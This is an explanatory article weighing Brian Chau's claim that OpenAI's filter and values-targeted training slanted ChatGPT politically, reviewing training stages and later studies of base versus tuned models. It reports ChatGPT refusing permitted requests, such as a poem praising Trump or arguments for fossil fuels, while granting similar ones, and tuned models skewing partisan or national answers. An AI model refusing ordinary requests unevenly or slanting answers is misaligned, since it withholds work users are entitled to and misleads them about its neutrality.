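# Brian Chau's critique of political bias in ChatGPT

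## What Chau wrote and how ChatGPT was trained

Brian Chau, a software engineer and writer, argued in December 2022 and early 2023 that OpenAI had helped give its chatbot, ChatGPT, a left-wing slant. A common explanation at the time was that ChatGPT had learned the slant from internet text. Chau granted that this might account for some of it, but pointed to two things OpenAI had done deliberately. It had built a filter that flags text as hateful, and it had published a method for training a model further on answers written to express chosen values. Chau thought this training was cheap enough for other people to retrain models too. Chau's remedy was therefore "pluralism", meaning that many models with different values would be available instead of one.

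Chau worked from public documents and did not work at an AI laboratory. The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, introduced Chau in 2023 as a mathematician by training and an informatics olympiad gold medallist who wrote software for a living and posted about politics outside work. Chau later founded the Alliance for the Future, a Washington think tank that opposes most proposals to regulate AI, and has since left it. The think tank's manifesto has a section on AI as a free speech issue.

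The earliest piece is an article of 20 December 2022 in the British online magazine UnHerd (2022). It discusses OpenAI's "explicit policies" alongside the internet-text explanation and describes how the filter works. Chau looked up the people who wrote OpenAI's paper on the filter, found no overt partisans among them, and did not allege a plot. The article attributes the pressure to sources outside the company, above all American discrimination law, which Chau believed makes it legally dangerous for a firm to state certain true findings. It warns that if language models took over the routine writing of corporations, government agencies and newsrooms, they might, in the wrong hands, "permanently catechise a particular ideology".

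A two-part "OpenAI series" followed on Chau's newsletter, which runs on the publishing platform Substack. Part 1 covered the filter and what Chau calls "values-based training", and Chau regarded the OpenAI papers behind it as a smoking gun. Part 2, From the New World's *Why it’s easy to Brainwash ChatGPT (OpenAI series, Part 2)*, is an undated primer for lay readers on how machine learning works and why, for that reason, political retraining is easy. Then came a podcast of an hour and three-quarters on 12 February 2023, Moment of Zen's *Why is ChatGPT so woke, the arc of tech is centralization*, in which Chau and the hosts discussed whether any of this mattered much. ("Woke" is the critics' label for systems that they think favour socially progressive views.)

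It is hard to trace how far the argument spread. On 7 February, Duggan (2023), a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation, quoted the UnHerd article's warning about bureaucracies in a story about tests that the researcher David Rozado had run on OpenAI's filter. The story did not include Chau's account of how the slant got into the system.

### The first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people began arguing about its politics within days. On 2 December Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, wrote that the censorship pressure on social media "pales in comparison" with what was coming for AI. The next day Andreessen wrote that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship are "the same thing". On 4 December Andreessen predicted that this pressure and the backlash against it would define the next century, with search and social media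 as the "opening skirmishes". The blog Chicago Boyz reprinted the three posts, which precede Chau's article by more than two weeks. Chau proposed a mechanism by which ChatGPT had been slanted and cited documents to support it, which Andreessen had not done in these posts.

Some critics thought that OpenAI's safeguards did too little to prevent bias, unlike Andreessen, who feared that such safeguards would go too far. On 4 December the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, posting as spiantado (2022), called ChatGPT impressive but wrote that OpenAI had not come close to solving the problem of bias. Alba (2022) discussed the same kind of failure in the Bloomberg article *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*.

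On 23 December Alex Epstein, the author of *Fossil Future*, reported that ChatGPT now refused to argue for fossil fuels, which it had previously done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was "unintended". Another user who asked a similar question got a list of points in favour of fossil fuels, and when the writer at Chicago Boyz tried Epstein's exact wording a couple of days later, ChatGPT produced a decent essay on their benefits. OpenAI (2022) had warned in its launch announcement that answers could change with a slight rephrasing or on a second attempt. A screenshot from those weeks is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT could give a certain answer, but not that it usually did. The Chicago Boyz writer also thought that the phrase "goes against my programming", in the answer Epstein got, pointed to human intervention. That inference is weak, because a language model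 generates statements about itself in the same way as any other text, so they don't show what its engineers did.

### One request, four stages

On 1 February 2023, a Twitter user showed that ChatGPT would not "write a poem about the positive attributes of Trump" but would write one about Joe Biden, then president. The tweet drew 29 million views, according to *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (Albergotti, 2023). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since broken with the company, called the matter "a serious concern". A slant in such answers could come from the model's three stages of training or from a separate filter.

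**Pre-training** is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of writing. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Over billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason and, as OpenAI concedes in the same post, some of the biases in those sentences. The result is called a base model. ChatGPT's base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.

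A base model given the request for a Trump poem continues it as similar text tends to continue, rather than following it as an instruction. The result might be a poem, a sarcastic poem or an argument in a comments section. If the training text contains more admiring prose about Biden than about Trump, the continuations will lean the same way. Rozado's guess, which Chau quoted in UnHerd and thought incomplete, was that the internet text probably contained too much from "establishment sources of information", whose staff are mostly left-liberal. Pre-training explains the refusal less well. People online seldom respond to a request for a poem by explaining politely, as an assistant would, that they would rather stay out of politics, so that habit more likely came from a later stage of training.

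**Supervised fine-tuning** comes next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the supervised kind, people write the answers they want and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The paper's model, InstructGPT, started from the older base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test, and the training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

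OpenAI's examples of its guidance to the people who rate answers include "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", but trainers can reasonably disagree about whether a poem praising a politician takes a position. Asked for such a poem, one trainer might write it, while another might write a short paragraph on why an AI should not take sides. If the trainers consider Trump controversial but not Biden, they will apply an even-handed rule unevenly, and the model will learn to do the same.

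Values-targeted training, which Chau calls "values-based training", also belongs at this stage. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned a model on a dataset written to reflect a predetermined set of values. OpenAI did not list this method among the training steps it described when it launched ChatGPT. Chau writes, "First it learns to read, then it learns the political dogma". He is right about the order, but whether the model learns political dogma is disputed.

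The third stage is **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, in which people mostly rank answers instead of writing them. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to each of the 33,000 prompts in the training set, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance moves further from 50% as the gap between the scores widens. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

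This last step can magnify a lean in the graders' preferences. In a hypothetical example, graders prefer a polite refusal to a Trump poem in three comparisons out of four, but prefer the poem just as often when it is about Biden. The reward model will score the refusal about 1.1 points above the poem for Trump and 1.1 points below it for Biden. Training then favours giving the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, rather than three times out of four, limited mainly by a penalty for drifting too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. A moderate preference among graders can therefore become an almost fixed habit in the chatbot. A documented case unrelated to politics is ChatGPT's wordiness, which OpenAI admitted at launch and attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, and partly to optimising too hard for the score.

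Albergotti traces ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Trump to this stage. The graders would have marked down incendiary answers on any subject. Writing about Trump is full of insults, so the model may have learned to refuse requests simply because they contained his name. Unnamed people at OpenAI told Albergotti that the company had never written a rule or trained the model specifically to avoid Trump, and that they could not explain some of these refusals. They had an interest in giving that answer, but it is consistent with how the training method works.

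OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers cast doubt on Albergotti's claim that the graders judged only how good an answer sounded and not whether it "said the right thing". Less than two weeks after Albergotti wrote this, OpenAI published part of the guidelines, covering political and controversial topics. OpenAI told reviewers to favour no political group, and called any bias that appeared regardless "bugs, not features".

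Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to the base model about as often as the first group had. That is reassuring about taste in summaries and stories, but it is little evidence about politics, and the researchers wrote that they still needed to study requests on which people disagree about the right behaviour.

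The two later stages have a large effect even though they use little data. Contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the base model GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This supports Chau's case insofar as it shows how much a company's choices after pre-training can change what users see, but it does not show the political direction of the change.

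The **content filter** is a separate model from the chatbot. It scores text for categories such as hate or violence and flags it when a score passes a threshold. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter OpenAI built, which covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI used the public version, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe content in ChatGPT, and said it expected the filter to miss some unsafe text and flag some safe text.

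Praise of a politician fits none of those categories, so the filter is unlikely to explain the case of the Trump poem. It might apply to a request for verses mocking Trump's voters, because its definition of hate covers abuse of "specific chosen groups". Someone has to choose those groups and decide when mockery becomes abuse, and Markov and colleagues acknowledged that the lines between their categories are "inherently subjective". Either decision could introduce a slant.

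A user can sometimes distinguish the filter's effects from the model's output. The filter can attach a warning to a text or block it, but when ChatGPT writes a paragraph explaining why it is declining to write about Trump, that paragraph is the model's output and results from training. This distinction matters for Chau's article of 20 December. Its leading example was a set of questions that the political writer Richard Hanania had asked ChatGPT, and Chau attributed the answers to the filter.

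## The evidence Chau took from OpenAI's own papers

OpenAI documents a filter with a category called "hate", and in building it labelled negative statements about groups of people as hateful. Chau argued that some of these statements are true, so OpenAI suppresses some true statements. Chau objected specifically to the "hate" label, which Chau thought people had often abused to censor opinions, or even facts, that conflict with socially progressive views. Chau did not object to filtering in general, and granted in UnHerd that almost everyone accepts limits on threats and on sexual content involving minors.

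Chau uses selfishness as an example, drawing on the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about people's beliefs that has run for over 40 years and covers 120 countries. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey to study the values in GPT-3's answers. Chau says the survey finds that nations differ in selfishness and that Americans describe themselves as more self-interested. Chau adds that "no doubt" the answers would also differ between "protected classes", the groups that discrimination law covers, and that the filter would probably class any mention of such statistics as hate.

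Chau gives no figures from the survey, and both the difference between protected classes and the prediction about the filter are guesses. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had announced in August that developers using OpenAI's models could use the filter for free. Any of these developers could have run a few sentences about the survey through it, but Chau reports no such test.

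### What the templates were for

Chau's quotation from the filter paper begins "We mitigate the issue by curating a synthetic dataset". He left out the previous sentence, which describes the issue. Earlier versions of the filter had classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues blamed bias in the training data. They found a similar error with "all immigrants." and suspected it arose because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. The filter had apparently learned to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse.

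To stop the filter from flagging the mere mention of a minority, the researchers used templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled the sentence hateful when the subject was a real group, such as "Latino", and safe when it was a random object, such as "black blanket". From many such pairs, the filter can learn that neither a group's name nor "selfish" is hateful by itself, but that the two together may be.

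Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples raised the filter's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the filter catches. A perfect filter scores 1. The templates were only a partial fix, since also adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised the score to 0.843.

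These numbers don't resolve Chau's complaint, because "really hateful" here means that OpenAI's labellers called a text hateful. A filter could score a perfect 1 and still enforce a definition that Chau rejects. Chau was also right that the labels in the templates imply that a flat statement that some real group is selfish is hateful. The procedure doesn't check whether such a statement is true.

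Chau misread Markov and colleagues' paper when he wrote that a remark about the survey result would likely be hate "according to the paper". The paper counts "derogatory stereotypes" as hateful, but not a "neutral statement referring to group identity" or someone else's hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. "Americans are selfish" is a stereotype, but "Americans describe themselves as more self-interested in the World Values Survey" is a neutral statement about a group, so by the paper's definitions the filter should let it through.

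Chau's claim is more plausible as a prediction of what the filter would actually do, because the filter made many mistakes. Before the researchers patched it, it gave high hate scores to text containing a "#" and to sentences with words such as "black", even when they were about cats. They conceded that the word "gay" could still raise the score and that they "could not fully eliminate the issue". The filter could easily flag a report of the survey's results by mistake, because the report puts a group's name next to an unflattering adjective, and the templates trained the filter to treat that combination as suspect. But these errors don't all favour progressives, since a filter that reacts to the word "gay" will also flag an appeal for gay rights.

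The only part of Chau's inference that holds up is that OpenAI's filter does not check whether a statement is true. It will flag some true generalisations if a writer states them without qualification, and it may flag carefully worded ones by mistake. Chau's evidence cannot show how often either happened to ChatGPT's users.

Other parts of the same paper support Chau's suspicion about the word "hate" better than the passage about templates does. It cites a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with ordinary crowd workers about what counts as hate speech, so what a filter flags depends partly on who labels its examples. OpenAI tried to make its labellers consistent by giving them detailed instructions and going over borderline cases with them. It then audited samples of their work, treating the auditors' labels as the correct ones. This made the labels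 more uniform, but it left the final decision about what was hateful to OpenAI's own staff. Markov and colleagues also acknowledged that much of their data came from "a US-centric context".

OpenAI has since specified which groups it means. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as hostility based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. The list does not include political allegiance. Abuse of unlisted groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment, so an insult to Republicans or Democrats as such presumably would too. The document repeats the account of the "selfish" templates almost word for word.

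### A filter does not write answers

Even a badly slanted filter could not have produced most of what people complained about. Markov and colleagues state that their model cannot generate text, so it cannot add a caveat or change an essay's emphasis. If ChatGPT answered Hanania's questions in its own sentences, the cause must be how OpenAI trained the chatbot.

The filter could affect ChatGPT's answers indirectly, through the training data. Markov and colleagues note that developers can use such classifiers to clean a language model's training text. If a developer removed everything the filter flagged, the text would contain fewer harsh statements about groups, including true ones, and the model's answers might change as a result. Chau did not make this argument in UnHerd, and Markov and colleagues describe this as a possible use of classifiers in general, without saying that OpenAI did it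 for ChatGPT.

### Training a model on chosen values

The other paper in Chau's case, the PALMS study, does concern the model that writes the answers. Solaiman and Dennison carried out the study at OpenAI and published it in 2021. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the company developed the method while helping a customer get respectful behaviour from a model.

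Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice and inequality, political opinion, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. For each one they wrote a position the model should take. They also wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"), and ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?"). A professional writer answered all 80 in 40 to 340 words each, following outlines for the ten targeted questions. The researchers checked the other answers against the positions and changed them where necessary.

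Next they fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on two passes through the 80 examples. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Because any well-written text might improve a model's behavior, they also trained a control version of each model on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, not chosen for their point of view.

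Each model answered 40 new questions, five per category, three times. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The models trained on the 80 examples scored significantly higher in every category, and the largest models improved the most. On health questions, the largest model's average rose from 3.20 to 4.56. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the models had learned something more general than the 80 example answers.

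The researchers also used an automatic tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The trained models scored lowest, the unmodified models highest, and the controls in between. The training hardly reduced general ability, since the largest model's score changed by less than one percentage point on most of 18 tests of arithmetic, reading and trivia. The biggest drop was about two points, in six-digit addition.

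ForkLog, a technology news site, reproduced an example of the difference. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the untrained model produced a description of an old man with grandchildren and no wife, who had reached the end of his life healthy and wise. The trained model's answer was that it depends on whom you ask, followed by several views of beauty. The second answer is plainly more useful, but it also matches the position Solaiman and Dennison had written for that category, that attractiveness is subjective.

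### Whose positions they were

One of Chau's readers reposted OpenAI's whole list of positions on a discussion forum as an explanation of the company's bias. Few people would dispute some of the entries, such as opposing terrorism or sex without consent, but others are easier to dispute. Under injustice, the model should "oppose human injustices and inequalities, or work that exacerbates either". The sentence does not distinguish unequal treatment, which nearly everyone condemns, from unequal results, which many conservatives and libertarians think a fair society will produce. The explanatory notes also have a political flavour. The researchers warn that promoting one standard of beauty risks reinforcing "imperialist ideals", and they list white supremacy under terrorism without naming any other ideology there.

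OpenAI said it based the positions largely on American and international human rights law and on "Western social movements for human equality", such as the US civil rights movement. A critic on the right can accept the civil rights movement and still doubt that everything now done in the name of equality follows from it. Other details are evidence against a partisan reading. The paper's list of protected groups includes political opinion and, explicitly, majority demographics. Its position on politics is "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law", although much depends on who decides when the exception applies.

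Solaiman and Dennison wrote that the behaviour they aimed at was "not intended to be universally valid" and that the power to decide on such behaviour "cannot rest in any one entity". They said their positions came from one cultural lens, influenced by US law and industry priorities, both largely shaped by powerful institutions. OpenAI said that its customers should choose the values for their own applications. Chau's complaint about one company setting one set of values for everybody is close to a warning the researchers had already published.

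The study also did not measure whether the training moved a model to the left. Its raters judged how well answers fitted the written positions, and the researchers reported the raters' gender, race and age but not their politics. Only one of the 40 test questions, "Are Democrats or Republicans better?", asked the model to compare the parties, and the high-scoring answer took no side. A few others, such as "Should two men be allowed to marry?", concern issues that divide the parties, but the researchers filed that one under injustice and inequality, where the model was supposed to take a stand. Years later, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* described a direct test, which looks for answers that voice personal political opinions or cover the two sides unevenly. No such test exists for the PALMS models, so Chau's "smoking gun" shows that a company wrote down values and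 successfully trained them into a model, but it does not show the size or even the direction of any party slant.

### Was ChatGPT trained this way?

In Part 2 of the series on From the New World, Chau assumes that it was. The example is ChatGPT's summary of arguments by Caldwell, presumably Christopher Caldwell, a critic of American civil rights law. Chau calls the summary an "incoherent, self-contradictory mess" and attributes it to a conflict between Caldwell's arguments and ChatGPT's "values-based training". But a garbled summary could have other causes. Early ChatGPT garbled many things, and graders who disliked an argument could have produced the same effect without any list of positions.

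The best evidence for Chau's assumption is a tweet from OpenAI on 10 June 2021, which ForkLog reproduced. OpenAI wrote of the PALMS method that "we are already incorporating this in our safety efforts". This shows that OpenAI intended to use the method. But in its announcement the same day, OpenAI called the technique "still nascent" and asked for customers willing to try it, and it didn't release ChatGPT until almost 18 months later. OpenAI does not say in any of the documents discussed here that it trained ChatGPT on the PALMS examples or on a similar list of positions.

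OpenAI might have used PALMS on ChatGPT without mentioning it. PALMS is a form of supervised fine-tuning, and ChatGPT also went through a supervised stage, so OpenAI could have mixed a few dozen PALMS-style answers into it. Their effect would be hard to predict, because the PALMS models were fine-tuned only on such answers. Eighty examples would make up about 0.6% of a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, which had roughly 13,000 prompts.

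The larger gap in Chau's evidence is RLHF, the stage based on people's rankings of answers. Solaiman and Dennison's raters also scored answers, but only to evaluate the models. The researchers used the results to improve their examples and never trained a model to maximise the scores. Chau makes no specific argument about RLHF in either the UnHerd article or Part 2. He comes nearest in Part 2, where he explains that a model adjusts itself according to how close its answers are to a desired answer, which a human may supply. This is true of supervised fine-tuning, but leaves out the contractors who rank answers and the reward model that generalises from their rankings.

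The omission matters because, on the day ChatGPT launched, OpenAI named RLHF as part of its training, and the company had already admitted that the preferences of its contractors and researchers steered the result. Chau could have used that admission, which concerns a method OpenAI definitely applied to ChatGPT. It is better evidence than either of the papers he relied on for the general claim that the company's choices shaped the answers.

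### Where the pressure came from

Chau concluded that the filter came from "external laws and organisations", not from any employee's wish to censor, and he did not blame the people who built OpenAI's systems for the slant. The search for partisans among the filter's eight authors had turned up one with an interest in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and another who had been a consultant at McKinsey.

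Chau meant discrimination law, and he took the idea that it distorts companies' incentives from Hanania. On this account, fear of the legal consequences is enough to make managers hide unwelcome facts about protected groups, even at a firm without ideologues, and a filter is an easy way to do it. As evidence, Chau quoted one sentence from a paper with an author at OpenAI, without giving the paper's title. The sentence describes the legal concept of protected classes as "a useful initial framework" for thinking about some biases in language models.

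The groups in OpenAI's current definition of hate look much like a list of protected classes, and Solaiman and Dennison took theirs from American and United Nations guidelines. Borrowing from the law doesn't show that the researchers feared lawsuits, since people can use a legal list because it is convenient and familiar. Solaiman and Dennison explicitly raised a legal concern about medicine, where a model that diagnoses illnesses might amount to practising without a licence, but they didn't mention liability in their reasoning on injustice and inequality. They argued that the topic was too complex for a complete set of positions, but that "lack of a position is still a position".

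A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's customers wanted a filter. Markov and colleagues give "brand risk" as one reason a business might need to control what a model produces. When they announced the filter, they wrote that it makes products less likely to say "the wrong thing". Their example was Inworld, a company that makes AI characters and used the filter to keep them suitable for their audiences. A firm like that would not want its characters to insult ethnic groups even if discrimination law did not exist. The same motive accounts for the filter's other categories, such as sexual content, violence and self-harm, which discrimination law does little to explain.

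Chau claimed that the law makes it illegal to state true findings, but cited no statute or court case under which a company would be liable because its chatbot reported survey results. Chau could reply that customers are among the "external organisations" in the article, and that companies fear this kind of embarrassment partly because of decades of discrimination law. That is possible, but it would make the law a distant cause, which is a weaker claim than the one Chau made.

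## Whether fine-tuning causes the slant and how easily it can be changed

In *Why it's easy to Brainwash ChatGPT*, Chau argues that a small amount of training can change a model's politics because a model like GPT-3 can already write from a progressive point of view, among many others. "The different biases are all already available", so later training only has to make the model use a particular one when certain topics come up. Chau had once joked that OpenAI might have told the model to write about race like a left-wing *New York Times* columnist, and he later came to think this was fairly close to the truth. If he was right, replacing a slant would also take little training.

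Most people feel uncomfortable when two of their ideas conflict, and try to reconcile them. Chau argues that a language model has no such discomfort, so ChatGPT could mix Caldwell's arguments with contrary views from its training without resolving the contradiction. His example is ChatGPT's muddled summary of Caldwell. He doubts that a left-wing person paid to write the same summary would have produced anything like it. He may be right, but one bad summary can only illustrate the idea.

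Chau suggests that the model's attention mechanism, the component that sets how much each word in a text influences the processing of the others, chooses the outlook. He pictures it sending a topic to one of several existing sub-processes, such as one that writes like a progressive. He adds that this explanation is "not an absolute" and simply matches the data OpenAI had produced. His caution was sensible, because attention weighs words against each other and does not pick from a set of existing sub-processes. The studies below compare only what models write, so they can't show which component chooses the outlook. They can test the simpler claim that base models produce opinions from both sides and later training makes one side's opinions dominate.

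### Retraining a model for under $300

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) soon supported Chau's claim about cost. It reports that Rozado built a right-leaning model, RightWingGPT, from a close relative of ChatGPT for less than $300 in computing. The training set had 354 right-leaning answers to political quiz questions and 224 longer answers, some inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Rozado enlarged the set by using another OpenAI model to reword the questions. The model's answers were consistently right of centre on quizzes left out of the training. Like the PALMS result with 80 examples, this fits Chau's account, since a few hundred answers seem too few to teach a model conservatism from nothing.

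The $300 retraining cost excludes Rozado's work on the answers and the far larger sum OpenAI had spent on pre-training. Rozado also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so this cheap retraining depended on the company's permission. RightWingGPT was not built from ChatGPT itself, so it did not show that anyone could undo ChatGPT's slant.

A later experiment, reported in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), came closer. It started from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI had already trained for chat, and fine-tuned three versions. LeftWingGPT was trained on publications such as *The Atlantic*, a new RightWingGPT on publications such as *National Review*, and DepolarizingGPT on writing that tries to integrate the two sides. The left and right versions each used more than 30,000 snippets of text, many more than the first RightWingGPT but still very little compared with pre-training. Both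 moved in the intended direction, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore create or override a slant, at least on quizzes, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI's fine-tuning gave ChatGPT its slant.

### Models before and after fine-tuning

Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes for the 2023 report. Fourteen classified its answers as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test classified them as moderate. Besides the training text, which Rozado had already blamed, the report listed the raters, their instructions and the designers' decisions as possible causes. Comparing base models with fine-tuned chat models is one way to narrow these down.

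In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's opinion polls to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it. For each question, they measured how far the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers were from a group's actual answers. The score is 1 − d/(N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers and d is the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale to match. If everyone in a group chose "a great deal" and the model always chose the next of four options, d would be 1 and the score would be 0.67.

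The four base models all matched political moderates best. OpenAI's davinci, for instance, scored 0.773 for similarity to conservatives and 0.774 for similarity to liberals. Text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, scored 0.683 and 0.721, so it was closer to liberals than to conservatives but less like either group than davinci was. Santurkar and colleagues found that it tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, often the most common one among liberals and moderates, and that it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Its answers therefore varied less than those of real liberals. On religion, it was closest to conservatives.

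Rozado found a similar contrast in 2024 after giving 11 quizzes, ten times each, to 24 chat models and five base models. Most chat models scored left of centre, and the base models scored close to the centre. But the base models' results looked almost exactly like those from random answers. About 42% of their responses were unusable, against 11% for the chat models, and the software that interpreted the rest agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time. Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive. A base model may have no slant, or it may have one that appears only after training has taught it to answer questions, even if that training is politically neutral.

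More recent comparisons have dealt with some of these problems. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, using 30 versions of each political statement. The base models averaged close to zero, and the tuned versions were further left in all three model families where the researchers could compare the two. The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the base models. One Llama 2 base model was moderately left when prompted for its opinion and far to the right when prompted with "please respond".

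Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of Chau's idea in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They put questions from a large survey of American voters to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged about −3 on the study's scale and strong Republicans about +4. Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left after tuning, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0, and all three finished near the strong Democrats. Llama's base model was already on the Democratic side, at −1.7. Random answering can't easily explain the base models' positions, because more than 85% of their usual answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

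Aldahoul and colleagues also found that the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and that tuning made the models more consistent. The second finding adds less than it seems to, because they coded each answer as +1 or −1 and measured inconsistency by the variance, which then depends only on how evenly the answers split. An even split gives a variance of 1 and a four-to-one split gives 0.64, so any model that moves from a nearly even mix to mostly liberal answers will count as more consistent.

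The mixture of liberal and conservative answers fits Chau's account, but it does not show that a model can argue either side of a single question. The Llama 2 model that changed sides when the wording changed is better evidence of that ability, if it understood the task. Santurkar and colleagues tested it more directly by telling models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group they were imitating, but they still matched some groups much better than others. Models therefore seem able to express the different outlooks Chau describes, though not equally well.

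Bladon and Bent (2026) found an even sharper change in a study of bias between countries, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military plane that had crossed a border, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the chat model was more favourable to its maker's country than the base model was, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models could have had preferences that their questions didn't reveal.

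The main evidence for the opposite view, that the slant starts in the training text, is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025). They sampled documents used to train three families of open models and classified their political leaning with other language models. The pre-training collections had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. For one family, Olmo 3, they could also examine data from two later stages, where the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5. The Olmo base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on a range of policy issues, but less strongly.

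Ceron and colleagues conclude that pre-training already establishes the match between the model's positions and those in its training data, because the correlation between the two across eight issues was about 0.9 for the base model and rose only to 0.96 after fine-tuning. But a weak slant and a strong one can both correlate perfectly with the same data, so fine-tuning could still have a large effect on the slant's strength. The correlation also doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

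Other results suggest that the effect of fine-tuning varies by question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports small or moderate effects on most questions but a reversal on a few, including one about stay-at-home parents. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between models' leanings on issues from US Supreme Court cases and data from their later training.

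On balance, later training strengthens the leftward slant in most of the model families that researchers have compared, often by a lot. Chau was right that internet text doesn't fully explain the slant. But the text probably isn't neutral either, and later training seems to amplify an existing slant at least as often as it creates a new one.

### Policy, raters or accident

Even if later training causes the slant, the reason could be a written policy, as Chau thought, or the preferences of the people who rate answers. It could also be an accident, as Albergotti argued about the Trump poem. These explanations can overlap, since raters or a badly worded policy could produce a slant that nobody intended.

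Albergotti's account, that the model had learned to avoid a name surrounded by insults, works best for the case it was meant to explain. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT's quiz answers a few weeks earlier favoured higher taxes on the wealthy and more immigration. Albergotti attributed that kind of bias to the internet, and also quoted the conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov, who thought some of ChatGPT's disclaimers looked "hard coded".

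The slant probably has a common cause, because unrelated accidents would not push models from many companies in the same direction. Rozado suggested that annotators everywhere might share certain cultural norms, or that other companies had trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, but he doubted that the second explanation applied to every model. He also warned against reading the 2024 results as evidence that companies had deliberately put political views into their models.

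There is some circumstantial evidence that raters contributed to the slant. The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best, such as liberals and the well educated, resemble the contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Almost none of those contractors were over 65, a group whose opinions all the models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial products. They also found that AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so training on human feedback doesn't inevitably move a model to the left, and something about how OpenAI did it mattered.

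Rozado ran the kind of test on the filter that Chau's article lacked. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each of many groups. The filter gave higher hate scores to insults about women than to the same insults about men, and to insults about Democrats than to those about Republicans. The party named in the sentence accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, and the filter gave little protection to old or poor people. Still, the difference between the parties is hard to attribute to written policy, because neither party is on OpenAI's published list of protected groups. The training examples or the people who labelled them are more likely sources.

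None of these studies trained the same base model twice, changing only the raters or only the instructions. That experiment would separate Chau's explanation from the one based on raters. Until someone does it with a model like ChatGPT, the evidence more strongly supports the general claim that something in later training causes the slant than the claim that a policy does.

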